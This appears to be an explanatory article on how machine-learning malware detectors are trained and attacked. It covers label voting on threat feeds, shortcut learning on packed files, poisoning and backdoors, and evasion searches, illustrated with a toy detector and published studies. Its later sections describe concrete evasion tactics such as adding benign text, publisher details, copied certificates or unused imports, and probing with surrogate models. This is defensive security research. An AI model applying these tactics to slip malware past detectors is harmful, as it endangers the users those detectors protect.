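# How attackers exploit the training of machine-learning malware detectors

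## How does a machine-learning malware detector learn, and from whose data?

Malware is software written to do harm, such as encrypting a victim's files for ransom or giving a stranger control of a computer. The older way to catch it relies on signatures, which are fingerprints or distinctive fragments that an analyst picks out of a malicious file. Antivirus programs then search every new file for them. This is fast, but it only finds malware that someone has already studied. A machine-learning malware detector, or detector for short, is a model that labels a file malicious or benign based on patterns in large numbers of earlier files, so it can catch malware that no analyst has seen. Security companies run detectors on their customers' computers to judge a file before it runs, and *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020)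 describes them as often the first line of defence for end users.

A detector learns from its training files, and companies take many of those from the public, which includes people who write malware. Attackers can change a malicious file so that a trained detector classifies it as benign (an evasion attack), or they can tamper with the training data to change what the detector learns (a poisoning attack). *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces evasion of spam filters back to 2004. It dates the first known poisoning attack, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms, to 2006.

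### From a submitted file to a label

Detectors are part of a wider exchange of cyber threat intelligence, which is information on attacks and malware that defenders collect, share and act on. NIST's glossary entry *Cyber Threat Intelligence* also requires that somebody has aggregated, analysed or enriched the raw information enough to give context for a decision. That raw information includes indicators (such as a network address that attackers use), attackers' tactics, alerts, written reports and tool configurations, according to NIST's entry *threat information*. Detectors learn from samples and labels that other people have shared, and their own verdicts become intelligence as soon as a company passes them on.

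Companies and researchers train malware detectors on threat feeds, which are streams of submitted files with labels. The best-known feed is VirusTotal, where anyone can upload a file they distrust. According to *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025), VirusTotal computes the file's hash, a short number that identifies its exact contents, to check whether it already has the file. If it doesn't, it sends the file to the antivirus engines of 71 outside vendors and stores their results for others to query. Smaller feeds, such as MalwareBazaar, also accept open submissions. *Measuring Malware Detection Capability for Security Decision Making* (2024) counts 635,000 unique malware samples that the security community gave to MalwareBazaar between September 2020 and November 2023.

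Submission is the first point that an outsider can reach, and reaching it takes no skill at all.

Security companies train on files from strangers mostly because they need so many. Severi and colleagues put the number at tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files. Benign files are the harder part, because harmless software varies so widely (in-house tools, twenty versions of the same program, the output of unusual compilers) and a detector is liable to flag any kind it wasn't trained on. Companies mix in smaller sets of files that they have vetted themselves, but vetting the whole stream would be very hard because of the number of specialists and tools required.

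VirusTotal reports how many antivirus engines flag a file as malicious. In an example from *MH-1M* (2025), an Android data set, 34 of 72 engines do. Whoever builds a training set has to turn that count, or one as low as 3 out of 72, into a label, the verdict of malicious or benign attached to each training file. They usually set a vote threshold, but there is no standard value. *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, by Zhu, Shi and colleagues, surveyed 115 academic papers that relied on VirusTotal. In 50 of them, one vote was enough to label a file malware; 15 required at least five votes, and a handful required half of all engines. *MH-1M* and *LAMDA* (2025), another Android data set, both recommend four votes. In *LAMDA*, raising the threshold from four votes to ten removes 58% of the malware samples.

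Zhu and colleagues tested files they already knew to be malicious or benign, and found that any threshold from 2 to 15 works well except on obfuscated programs. Legitimate developers sometimes obfuscate, or scramble, their code to protect trade secrets, and the engines raise so many false alarms on these programs that no low threshold separates benign from malicious files. The same experiments suggest that some engines do not analyse submitted files in depth.

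Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025), in *EMBER2024*, use a more careful rule for their public data set. They count a file as benign if no engine flags it in a scan at least 30 days after its first submission, and as malicious if five or more unrelated engines flag it. They discard the files in between. This produces clean labels but also keeps doubtful files out of the test set, so accuracy figures on EMBER2024 describe the clearer cases.

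That rule depends on the engines being unrelated, but antivirus vendors license engines from each other, buy each other up and sometimes copy each other's results. *MalDICT* (2023) identifies 11 products that use the BitDefender engine to some degree, so five votes can reflect a single engine's verdict. Combining the votes more cleverly does not help if they all share the same mistake. *AndroTruth* (2025) makes this point about tools that combine engines' names for malware families, and it applies equally to the malicious-or-benign label. Some of the voting engines are also machine-learning detectors themselves, so a new detector can end up learning from the output of other detectors.

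Votes also change with time. VirusTotal keeps upgrading its engines and rescanning the files it stores, as *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025) notes, and a file's label may change with each scan. Zhu and colleagues followed more than 14,000 files daily for over a year and found that more than half of all changes in an engine's verdict were reversed quickly, typically the next day. Yet 104 of the 115 papers they surveyed used a single snapshot of the votes. An early snapshot can miss malware, as with the 6,315 files in EMBER2024's "challenge set", which no engine flagged at first and which were labeled malicious only after a later scan. A company that used the first day's votes and took zero votes to mean harmless would have trained its detector to call all of those files benign.

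The vote is the second point an outsider can influence, though only indirectly. Submitters do not set the label themselves, but Lan, Demetrio and colleagues show in *Trust Under Siege* that submitters can sometimes influence it through label spoofing, which means getting antivirus engines to label a harmless file as malicious.

### From a file to a list of numbers

A training algorithm works on numbers, so the next step extracts features: measurements that stand in for the file. Static analysis takes them from the file without running it. Dynamic analysis runs the file inside a virtual machine and records what it does, for instance which files it opens and which addresses it contacts. Dynamic analysis gets closer to the question that matters, but a detector that has to decide before a program starts on a customer's computer can hardly wait for the program to finish. Severi and colleagues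 chose static detectors as their target for this reason: commercial products commonly use them for the check before execution. (A further family of static detectors skips hand-made features and reads the raw bytes.)

Two public data sets, each with its own feature set, dominate the experiments. The Windows data set, EMBER, first appeared in 2018 with support from the security company Endgame, and Joyce and colleagues count over 600 citations since. Their 2024 edition covers 3,238,315 files that people first submitted to VirusTotal between September 2023 and December 2024, in six formats including Android apps and PDFs. For legal reasons, it contains only identifiers, labels and features, not the files themselves, but it includes code that VirusTotal customers can use to download them.

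EMBER's current feature set describes each file by 2,568 numbers. Some are crude measures, such as the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, and its entropy, which measures how random the contents look and is high for compressed or encrypted data. Others count occurrences of 76 strings or text patterns that might hint at what the program does. Many come from the headers, the part of a Windows program that tells the operating system how to load it. The 2024 edition adds features for the digital signature a publisher uses to vouch for a program, including the number of certificates and whether the publisher signed its own certificate. It adds 88 more for the errors and warnings that a standard parser raises, because malware altered after compilation often fails to parse cleanly. Only the general, text and byte features apply to formats other than Windows programs, so those files are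 described by 696 numbers.

Drebin, the Android counterpart, is both a collection of apps and a way of describing them. According to Lan and colleagues, the description uses yes/no entries to record the permissions an app requests, the calls it makes to the system's built-in functions, and the network addresses in its code. For example, the entry for permission to send text messages is 1 if the app requests it and 0 otherwise. The entries don't record the order in which the calls occur. MaMaDroid, a rival feature set, captures order by estimating how likely each kind of call is to follow another.

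Whoever makes a file influences nearly all of these numbers by choosing its text, size and layout. EMBER and Drebin both record properties that tend to accompany malicious behaviour, which are weaker evidence than the behaviour itself.

### Training, on a toy detector

A toy detector with four yes/no features is enough to show how training works, and also how attacks on it work.

| Feature | Weight |
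|---|---|
| Suspicious system calls | +2 |
| Packed content (compressed or encrypted code that unpacks itself when run) | +1 |
| Text typical of known benign software | −1.5 |
| Publisher details | −1 |
| Bias (added to every file) | −1 |

To classify a file, the detector adds the weights of the features present to the bias and flags the file as malicious if the score exceeds 0. Malware with suspicious system calls and packed content scores 2 + 1 − 1 = 2, so the detector flags it. A word processor with familiar text and a named publisher scores −3.5. A small administration tool written for an office network, with suspicious system calls and none of the other features, scores 1, so the detector wrongly flags it.

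Nobody chooses the weights of a real detector by hand. Training finds them by minimising the average loss over the labelled files, where the loss is a number that grows as the score disagrees with the label:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the list of features of file $i$, $y_i$ is its label, $f_\theta$ is the detector's score, and $\theta$ is the weights and the bias together. A common loss is $\ell = \ln(1+e^{-ys})$, where $s$ is the score and $y$ is $+1$ for a malicious label and $-1$ for a benign one. The malware with score 2 then has a loss of 0.13 if it is labeled malicious and 2.13 if it is labeled benign.

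Training reduces the average loss by adjusting each weight by an amount that depends on how far the current score is from the label. For the file above, a correct label pushes the weights of its two features up with a force of about 0.12, while a wrong label pushes them down with a force of 0.88. It therefore takes about seven correctly labelled copies to cancel one mislabelled copy, so bad labels matter much more than their share of the whole set suggests. A file only changes the bias and the weights of features it has. A wrong label on a file with common features has little effect among millions of other files, but a few hundred wrong labels on files that share a rare feature may have very few correct labels to offset them.

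The formula measures only how closely the detector's outputs match the labels. If the labels are wrong, the detector with the lowest average loss is one that reproduces the wrong labels.

Real detectors are usually more complex than a weighted sum. The benchmark detector that Joyce and colleagues trained on EMBER2024 consists of 500 decision trees with up to 64 end points each, and each new tree corrects some of the error left by the earlier ones. Training still means reducing a loss over labelled files, as it does for the toy detector. The main difference is that the toy detector's arithmetic is simple enough to check by hand.

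Once the company deploys the trained detector, outsiders have a third point of access, because anyone who can install the product can feed it files and see how it responds. Malware and harmless software both change over the years, so old training data becomes misleading, an effect called concept drift. Companies respond by retraining the detector on new files from the threat feeds, which gives the submitter from the first step another chance to get files into the training data.

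### What false alarms do to the arithmetic

Two rates describe how good a detector is. The true positive rate is the share of malware it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of benign files it wrongly flags. The cut-off affects both. If the toy detector's owner raises the cut-off from 0 to 1, the office tool with score 1 correctly passes. Any malware that makes suspicious system calls but has none of the other three features also passes, because its features are identical to the tool's and no cut-off can separate the two.

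Even a low false positive rate matters because benign files usually far outnumber malware. Suppose 1,000 files in a million are malware. A false positive rate of 1% on the 999,000 benign files gives about 9,990 false alarms. A rate of 0.1% gives about 999, so even a detector that caught every piece of malware would raise about one false alarm for each piece it caught.

The EMBER2024 benchmark detector has a true positive rate of 94.48% at a false positive rate of 1%. In the same setting, it would catch about 945 of the 1,000 malicious files but also raise 9,990 false alarms, so only about one alarm in twelve would be real. On the EMBER2024 test set, about 99% of the same detector's alarms are correct, because half of the files there are malware. Joyce and colleagues are aware of the problem and note that many detection tasks need false positive rates below 0.1%.

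Vendors therefore avoid detectors that flag files too readily. Flagging a popular program on thousands of office computers is a serious problem, so they set the cut-off score high enough that very few benign files cross it and accept that some malware stays below. To slip a file past the detector, an attacker only has to bring its score below this high cut-off. Attackers can also ruin the detector without hiding any malware, by poisoning the training data until it flags harmless files. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early case of this kind, a 2008 laboratory attack on spam filters. The poisoned training messages contained long runs of words from legitimate email, and the filters came to flag more legitimate messages as spam.

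### What an attacker wants, controls and knows

The NIST taxonomy sorts attacks first by purpose. An availability attack makes the model useless for everybody, as with the spam filters. An integrity attack makes the model give the answer the attacker wants on particular inputs. Getting malware past a detector, by evasion or by poisoning, is an integrity attack. A privacy attack extracts information about the training data or the model. Malware attackers mostly use privacy attacks to copy a detector so that they can practise on the copy.

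Next come the attacker's capabilities, of which the taxonomy lists six. They fit the pipeline as follows.

| Capability | Meaning for a detector | Does an outsider have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Adding or altering training files | Yes, in part, through submissions to a threat feed |
| Testing data control | Altering the file that the deployed detector judges | Yes, the malware's author makes the file |
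| Query access | Sending files and reading the verdicts | Usually, for any product one can buy or install |
| Label limit | A restriction: the attacker does not set the labels | It normally holds, because antivirus engines vote, but label spoofing weakens it |
| Model control | Altering the trained weights | Rarely |
| Source code control | Altering the training software or a library that it uses | Rarely, though many libraries are open source |

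The last two rows set malware detection apart from much of the general literature on poisoning, where the victim often lets someone else train the model or downloads a finished one. Severi and colleagues argue that security companies are too cautious to do either and keep control of the training software. An attack in which the attacker supplies files but does not control their labels is called a clean-label attack. Vassilev and colleagues use malware to illustrate why this is the realistic case, since attackers can submit files to a platform but antivirus engines label them. One kind of attack, the backdoor, requires the capabilities in both of the first two rows, because the attacker has to plant a chosen pattern in training files and later put it into the malware. The detector learns to classify any file carrying that pattern as benign.

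Attackers differ in what they know about a detector as well as in what they control. A white-box attacker knows everything about the detector, including its training data and design. Few real attackers know this much, and researchers assume it mainly to measure the worst case. A black-box attacker sees only the detector's outputs. There are many cases between these two, and the most important for malware is the attacker who knows the detector's features but not the detector itself. EMBER's feature-extraction code is public, so anyone attacking a model trained on EMBER can know its features, but commercial vendors need not publish theirs. An attacker who cannot inspect a detector can also train a surrogate model, develop the attack against it, and hope that the attack works on the real detector. It often does, because models trained for the same task tend to learn similar decision boundaries.

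Severi and colleagues tested attackers across this range in the laboratory. The strongest can change the training data almost without restriction. Others see only part of the training set, have limited access to the target model or know little about its design. The last attacker, which they call "constrained", can change only certain features, and only to certain values, because the program must still work afterwards.

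That last constraint separates malware from the images on which researchers developed most of these attacks. A photograph is still a photograph after every pixel changes slightly. A detector's inputs live in a feature space, the lists of numbers by which it represents files, but an attacker has to deliver something in the problem space, the real files, which must still run after any change. Switching "packed content" from 1 to 0 in the toy detector's feature space means editing one number, but making that change in the problem space means shipping the program unpacked, which exposes its code to every signature the packing was meant to evade. Changing one feature also changes others. Adding text to a Windows program, for example, alters its size, byte counts and entropy, all of which EMBER records. Vassilev and colleagues cite several studies, of network traffic and phishing as well as malware,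 in which methods borrowed from image recognition produced lists of numbers that no working input could have. An attack tested only on feature lists may therefore look considerably stronger than it would be with real programs.

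## What wrong lessons can a detector learn when nobody has tampered with its data?

A detector can go wrong even when its labels are correct and no attacker has tampered with its training data. Training lowers the average loss by using any feature that separates malicious from benign programs in the sample, whether or not that feature is related to harm. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no bearing on what the program does is called a shortcut, and relying on one is called shortcut learning.

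The toy detector's two negative weights show how this happens. It subtracts 1.5 for text typical of known benign software and 1 for publisher details, though neither feature describes anything a program does. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 benign training files carry publisher details, and so do 269 of 1,000 malicious ones. If this were the detector's only feature, minimising the loss would give it the weight

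$$w = \ln\frac{269/500}{731/500} = \ln 0.368 \approx -1.0$$

The upper fraction is the ratio of malicious to benign files among those with publisher details, and the lower fraction is the same ratio among those without. The weight depends only on these counts. If we replace the benign files with 1,000 in-house tools, of which only 269 name a publisher, the weight becomes 0, even though the malware hasn't changed.

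Researchers have no agreed formal definition of a shortcut, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out. A useful one for malware comes from a paper on another problem, *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026). It splits the input $z$ into a core part and a spurious part, and requires that

$$z_{\text{spurious}} \not\perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in training}, \qquad z_{\text{spurious}} \perp y \mid z_{\text{core}} \ \text{ in deployment.}$$

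During training, the spurious part provides information about the correct answer $y$ that the core part doesn't, but it adds none once the model is in use. By this definition, whether a feature is spurious depends partly on the files the detector later examines, some of which attackers make.

### Packed or malicious?

The best-studied shortcut is treating any packed file as malware. Malware authors pack their code to hide it, but legitimate developers also pack programs to save space or make copying harder. A detector can learn this shortcut when most of the packed files in its training data are malware. *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) already included a test for it.

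Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues ran the most thorough early experiments in *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (2020). They collected 50,724 Windows programs whose labels three sources agreed on, and ran them in sandboxes (isolated test machines) to help determine which were packed. They then trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, on the programs' static features.

The first training set contained 3,956 unpacked benign files and 3,956 packed malicious ones. The detector seemed accurate on new files of the same two kinds, wrongly flagging 2.64% of the benign files and missing 3.82% of the malware. But it wrongly flagged 23.40% of 12,647 packed benign files.

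That is a bad result, but the detector still let most packed benign files pass, so it can't have learned packing alone. A second experiment isolates the effect better. The researchers packed the programs with nine widely used packers, then trained a detector on benign files from four of them and malware from the other five. For the test they swapped the groups, so benign files came from the packers previously used for malware, and malware from those previously used for benign files. Accuracy fell to between 0.01% and 12.57%, depending on how they divided the packers, whereas guessing would give 50%. To score near zero, a detector has to classify almost every file by its packer and ignore the program inside.

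Gibert, Totosis and colleagues (2024) later found in *Assessing the Impact of Packing on Machine Learning-Based Malware Detection and Classification* that detectors can also learn the opposite error. A detector trained on packed malware but no packed benign files learns that packing is malicious, while one trained on the reverse learns that packing is harmless.

Training on packed files of both classes makes a detector much less likely to mistake packing for a sign of malware. In an experiment by Aghakhani and colleagues on files they had packed themselves, the detector flagged 99.76% of packed benign files when its training set included none, and 16.03% when all the benign training files were packed. But when they ran the same experiment on files as they had found them, false positives on unpacked files rose from 3.18% to 16.24% as the share of unpacked files in the training set fell to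 zero.

The detector still often learned from features of packed files that don't describe behaviour. One of the most useful was a header field that gives the size of the program's initial data. This number tended to be larger in malware for five of the packers and smaller for three, and it hardly differed for one. A detector trained on files from one packer can therefore learn a pattern that is reversed in files from another. When the researchers left one packer out of training and tested on it, the false positive rate ranged from 5.16% to 83.06%, depending on the packer.

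Those results come from laboratory experiments, but in February 2019 the same team also tested commercial products by submitting benign and malicious files from each packer to VirusTotal. They looked at six engines that vendors described as machine-learning detectors using only static features. Depending on the engine and the packer, these flagged between 67% and 92% of the packed benign files. I would be cautious about inferring why, since nobody outside the vendors could inspect the engines, and a vendor may simply have decided to distrust certain packers. The figures are also more than seven years old.

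Such verdicts also end up as training labels. Aghakhani and colleagues packed 613 programs from a fresh installation of Windows 10 with one commercial packer, and more than ten engines flagged 564 of them. Anyone who labeled programs as malware when at least four engines flagged them would mislabel all 564. A detector trained on those labels would then learn to treat packing as a sign of malware, and the labels would look like independent evidence that it is.

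Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, used Aghakhani and colleagues' collection to study what detectors learn in place of the packing shortcut once the data no longer support it. They built six training sets, each with 4,396 packed malicious files and about as many benign ones, and raised the packed share of the benign files from none to all across the sets. To see what each detector relied on, they fitted a small decision tree to imitate its verdicts and examined the tree's main features by hand.

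With no packed benign files, the leading feature in four of five runs was a fragment that a common compiler leaves in unpacked programs. It occurred in 3,018 of the 4,396 benign files and in fewer than 400 malicious ones. When packed benign files were added, the detectors mostly switched to traces of signing certificates and scraps of text, and they kept using these even when every file was packed. Accuracy stayed above 90% throughout, yet Mohammed and Zhang judged 85–90% of the important features to be unrelated to malicious behaviour. A second type of detector gave similar results.

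The percentage is less certain than it looks, because it depends on how the researchers sorted features into behaviour and leftovers. The importance scores also describe the tree trained to imitate the detector, which may differ from the detector itself. When the researchers ran the method on EMBER, a single feature dominated in most runs, but it was a different feature each time. That could reflect how the detector works, but it could just as easily result from using very small trees. The switch from one kind of leftover to another is harder to dismiss, because the malware stayed packed and only the benign files changed.

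### Headers in place of code

One might hope to avoid such problems by dropping hand-made features and letting a neural network read the file's raw bytes. Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, checked what one such network, MalConv, had learned. They used a method called integrated gradients, which divides a detector's score among its inputs:

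$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $x$ is the file, $x'$ is a blank starting point (in this case an empty file), and $f$ is the detector's score. The method moves from the blank to the real file in small steps and adds up how much each input changes the score along the way. In the toy detector, a file with none of the four features scores −1, and the malware with suspicious system calls and packed content scores 2. The method divides the rise of 3 into 2 for the calls and 1 for the packing. That split is easy to see without the method, but MalConv has no readable weights, so the method is more useful there.

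The headers contributed more to MalConv's verdicts than any other part of the file. A region that current versions of Windows almost entirely ignore contributed to both malicious and benign verdicts. The paper's abstract overstates its findings when it claims that the network learned nothing meaningful from the code and data sections. Its measurements show that the program's code had a large influence, though smaller than that of the headers.

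Demetrio and colleagues then tested whether the ignored region affected verdicts. With full access to the network, they changed bytes only in that region of 60 malicious files, leaving the programs' instructions intact, and 52 of the files passed as benign. They note that the changes would not fool an analyst. A defender could also restore the region to its standard contents before scanning. That would block this attack, but the network would still rely on the other headers.

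In *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025) compared two networks that read raw bytes. They found that both rely on the empty spaces that compilers leave in a file, which makes them rely less on the compiled code. The data set was small and had equal numbers of malicious and benign files, so the results are weak evidence of how large the effect is in a commercial detector.

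### Files from different places

Many shortcuts come from the way the files are collected. Sampling bias means that the collected files do not represent those the detector will scan. Malware and benign software rarely come from the same source, and a training algorithm cannot distinguish differences between the sources from differences between the two classes.

For their Windows data set, Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Look Benign*, downloaded malware from MalwareBazaar and got benign files by installing standard applications and extracting the program files. This is a sensible way to get files that are almost certainly harmless, but files from one installation tend to share a publisher, a compiler and a set of libraries, and home-made or obscure software hardly appears. A detector could do well on such data by recognising professionally produced software.

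Aghakhani and colleagues wrote a packer that encrypts the whole program, so that static features should reveal nothing about the program inside. The detector should have had to guess, yet it reached 72.67% accuracy, mainly by using file size and entropy. The benign programs in the collection happened to be larger than the malicious ones, and encryption preserves that difference. Without those two features, accuracy dropped to 56.85%. The researchers traced the remaining advantage over guessing to how they had selected features, using a collection with more malware than benign files. When they selected features again from balanced data, accuracy was 50%.

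In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) checked 30 papers from leading security conferences for ten common pitfalls, including sampling bias and spurious correlations. Every paper had at least three of the pitfalls, and they found spurious correlations in a fifth of the papers. I suspect this is an undercount, because readers can't easily spot a shortcut when a paper treats its detector as a black box. Arp and colleagues advise against mixing data from incompatible sources, though they accept that researchers often can't remove sampling bias entirely. A later review, *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026), still recommends the list to anyone planning an experiment, but it does not repeat the survey.

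A high test score gives no protection against these faults. Researchers usually gather one collection and split it at random into training and test files, so whatever separates the classes by accident in one part also separates them in the other. The detector gets full marks for using the shortcut. (Random splits also mix old files with new ones, a different bias that belongs with the question of retraining.)

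Aghakhani and colleagues' first detector had a false positive rate of 2.64% in testing, which would mean about 26,000 false alarms on 999,000 benign files. If half of those files were packed, and the detector flagged 23.40% of the packed ones, it would raise about 130,000 false alarms, an overall rate of about 13%. Testing on more files from the same collection would only have made the 2.64% estimate more precise.

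Removing files with uncertain labels from the test set, as EMBER2024 does, can make matters worse. Arp and colleagues warn against it because it is a form of sampling bias. It helps to use a test set that deliberately breaks the suspected link, as the swapped packers did. But somebody has to suspect the link first, and even imperfect methods for explaining a detector's verdicts can help with that.

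### Are such features legitimate evidence?

A security vendor could fairly object to much of this, because a detector only has to estimate how likely a file is to be malicious, and it can do that without understanding the program. If malware really is packed more often, or names a publisher less often, ignoring that would discard useful information. Arp and colleagues concede part of this, noting that a correlation that is spurious in one setting may be a valid signal in another, depending on what the system is for.

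Packing is evidence that a file is malicious, but I think it is weak evidence. In a security vendor's files from 2015 to 2018, Aghakhani and colleagues found that 75% of the malware was packed, against as much as 50% of the benign files. At those rates, packing multiplies the odds that a file is malicious by 1.5. If one file in 1,000 is malware, a packed file has about a 1.5 in 1,000 chance of being malware. An earlier study they cite, which covered 3 million web downloads, found known packers on 58% of malicious and 54% of benign files, a difference so small that packing is almost worthless as evidence. But in a training set where all the malware and none of the benign software is packed, packing looks like near-proof that a file is malicious.

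The objection also assumes that the correlation will last, but malware authors gain from making their files resemble benign ones. Suppose they start adding publisher details until half of all malware carries them, the same share as among the benign files in the toy example. The feature then carries no information about whether a file is malware, but the detector still subtracts 1 for it, so the feature has become spurious in the formal sense given earlier.

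How quickly that happens depends on how hard the change is for the attacker. Giving up packing is hard, but adding signs of harmlessness is often easy. One such sign, according to Gibert and colleagues, is a signing certificate copied from another program. The copied signature would fail a proper check, but some detectors only record whether a certificate is present. Even features that seem to describe behaviour can be easy to add. Dautartas and colleagues built a detector that reads the list of system functions a program declares, and a program can declare functions it never uses. Adding 20 declarations typical of benign software to the malware's feature lists cut the share of malware caught from 87.5% to 30%. Researchers have exploited the same weakness in Cylance's commercial detector, which was biased in favour of a video game.

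In the toy detector, the malware that scores 2 can drop to −0.5 and pass by adding familiar text and publisher details, while keeping every suspicious system call. The vendor can't just delete the two negative weights, because negative weights also prevent false alarms. The office administration tool from the earlier example scores 1 because it makes the same system calls, but if its developer adds publisher details, the score drops to 0 and the tool passes. Some designers do forbid negative weights, and their detectors raise more false alarms on tools like that one.

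## How is malicious code changed so that a trained detector passes it?

The toy malware that passes once it carries familiar text and publisher details is a small example of an evasion attack. Researchers treat the search for such changes as an optimisation problem: among the changes that keep the program working, find one that brings the detector's score below its cut-off. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, write it roughly like this:

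$$\min_{T \in \mathcal{T}} \; f_\theta\big(\varphi(T(z))\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad T(z) \text{ behaving like } z$$

Here $z$ is the malicious file and $T$ is a series of changes drawn from the set $\mathcal{T}$ of changes the attacker can make. The function $\varphi$ turns a file into its list of features, and $f_\theta$ is the detector's score, as before. The search takes two steps on the toy detector.

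| File | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Malware with suspicious system calls and packed content | 2 | Malicious |
| The same, with familiar text added | 0.5 | Malicious |
| The same, with publisher details added as well | −0.5 | Benign |

The program does the same harm at −0.5 as it did at 2.

The attacker only needs a score low enough to pass. If the vendor had raised the cut-off to 1 to avoid flagging the office administration tool, the text alone would have been enough. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues, 2018) lists such cautious cut-offs among the weaknesses that attackers exploit. Some attackers push the score well into the benign range. This takes more changes, but the file then still passes if the detector differs a little from what they expected.

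### Why programs are harder to change than images

An attacker can alter an image's pixels directly by following the gradient, the direction in which a score changes fastest. Altering a program is harder because the attacker may know exactly which list of features would pass but have no method for turning that list back into a working file. Many programs share the same list, and many lists correspond to no program.

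Pierazzi and colleagues prove that if no permissible list of features passes the detector, no real program can pass either. An attacker can therefore search the lists first and stop if none passes. They also prove that if the attacker can set every feature to any value, a passing list guarantees that a real program can pass. An attacker can come close to this level of control with pixels, but not with software.

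Attackers mostly change a malicious program by adding to it, because removing code may also remove the malicious behaviour. The changed program must still behave like the original. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave alike, so researchers run the same tests on both and compare the results. The file should also look plausible to an analyst who opens it, and the changes should survive any cleaning the defender does before classification, such as deleting code that can never run. One Android attack kept the malware working by only declaring extra features in the app's manifest, but a defender could spot permissions that the app never used.

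Code that an attacker adds to introduce one feature may depend on other code that introduces more. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) records these side effects in a matrix $E$, with a row for each feature and a column for each possible change. An entry is 1 if the change adds the feature, −1 if it removes it and 0 otherwise. For a detector that adds up feature weights $w$, the product $w^\top E$ gives the effect of each change on the score, provided the file doesn't already have the added features.

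Consider an unpacked version of the toy malware, which scores 1. Familiar text has the largest negative weight, so it looks like the best thing to add. But suppose the attacker can only add it in compressed form, which also switches on the packing feature. With columns for the text and the publisher details, the calculation is

$$w^\top E = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 & -1.5 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.5 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

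The text lowers the score only to 0.5, so the detector still flags the file, while publisher details lower it to 0 and the file passes. An attacker who looked only at the weights would have chosen the text.

Pierazzi and colleagues tested an attack they designed in the laboratory on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, assuming an attacker who knows everything about the detector. The attack copies pieces of code from benign apps into malware, arranged so that they never run. Every modified app got past both a detector built on Drebin features and a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. Each app took minutes to produce. But the 100% success rate leaves out apps on which the attack software failed, and the only practical check on behaviour was whether the app installed and started on an emulated phone.

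Scano and colleagues later ran the published code on 100 malicious apps. It built modified versions of 4 for the ordinary detector and none for the hardened one. After they repaired one fault, it built all 100 and all of them passed, but none of the 50 they tested would run. After a second repair, all 50 ran, and 32 made the same system calls as the originals (the paper's text gives 38, its results table 32). The attack also had more side effects than estimated, changing an average of 20.7 features per app against the ordinary detector instead of the estimated 5.

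These researchers propose a rival attack that adds or disguises single elements rather than whole pieces of code. On average it changed 1 feature against the ordinary detector and 6.2 against the hardened one, and 46 of 50 apps kept their behaviour. The researchers have a reason to find fault with other attacks, but a crash is strong evidence that an app no longer works. For AdvDroidZero, another published attack, they estimate that the success rate against a Drebin detector falls from 84% to 48% once broken apps no longer count. Older success rates in this literature are probably too high, at least where nobody compared the apps' behaviour before and after modification.

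### Searching with gradients, scores or verdicts

An attacker's search method depends on what they can learn about the detector. With a copy of the detector, they can compute its gradient if the score varies smoothly, as it does in a neural network. For the toy detector, the gradient is the list of weights, so the attacker can see that familiar text is worth 1.5 and publisher details 1 without testing any files. Detectors made of decision trees, like the EMBER2024 benchmark, give no useful gradient because their score stays flat until a feature crosses a split, then jumps.

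An attacker who sees only the detector's scores can try the changes one at a time. Adding the text lowers the toy malware's score from 2 to 0.5, and adding the publisher details alone lowers it from 2 to 1, so the attacker learns both weights from two queries. In real detectors the features interact, and attackers often use genetic algorithms, which keep the lowest-scoring variants, alter and recombine them, and repeat. Anderson and colleagues describe an attack of this kind by Xu and colleagues, which produced nearly 17,000 evasive variants from 500 malicious PDFs and had a 100% evasion rate against two detectors.

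An attacker who sees only verdicts learns much less than one who sees scores. The toy detector returns "malicious" if the attacker adds only the text or only the publisher details. The verdict changes only when both are added, so the attacker learns nothing from testing one change at a time. With 20 possible changes there are $2^{20}$ combinations, over a million, and a vendor might well notice that many submissions. Dang and colleagues, whose method Anderson and colleagues also describe, recovered something like a score by counting how many alterations a file needed before the verdict flipped and treating a smaller count as progress.

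An attacker can also do most of the searching on a surrogate model. In an attack called MalGAN, the attacker trains a neural network to imitate the target's verdicts and then computes gradients on the imitation. Its designers, Hu and Tan, reported that it bypassed the target every time. Anderson and colleagues object that the attacker had to know the target's complete set of features. MalGAN also produced only lists of features, and Dautartas and colleagues note that nobody had shown how to turn them into real Windows programs.

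### Why an attack on one model works on another

Suppose the attacker trains a surrogate of the toy detector on other files from the same kinds of sources. Familiar text is more common in benign files there too, so the surrogate also gives it a negative weight, though a slightly different one. Say the surrogate's weights are +1.8 for system calls, +1.2 for packing, −1.6 for familiar text and −0.8 for publisher details, with a bias of −1. The malware scores 2 on the surrogate. Adding familiar text lowers the score to 0.4, and adding publisher details lowers it to −0.4. The attacker then submits the modified file to the real detector, where it scores −0.5 and passes.

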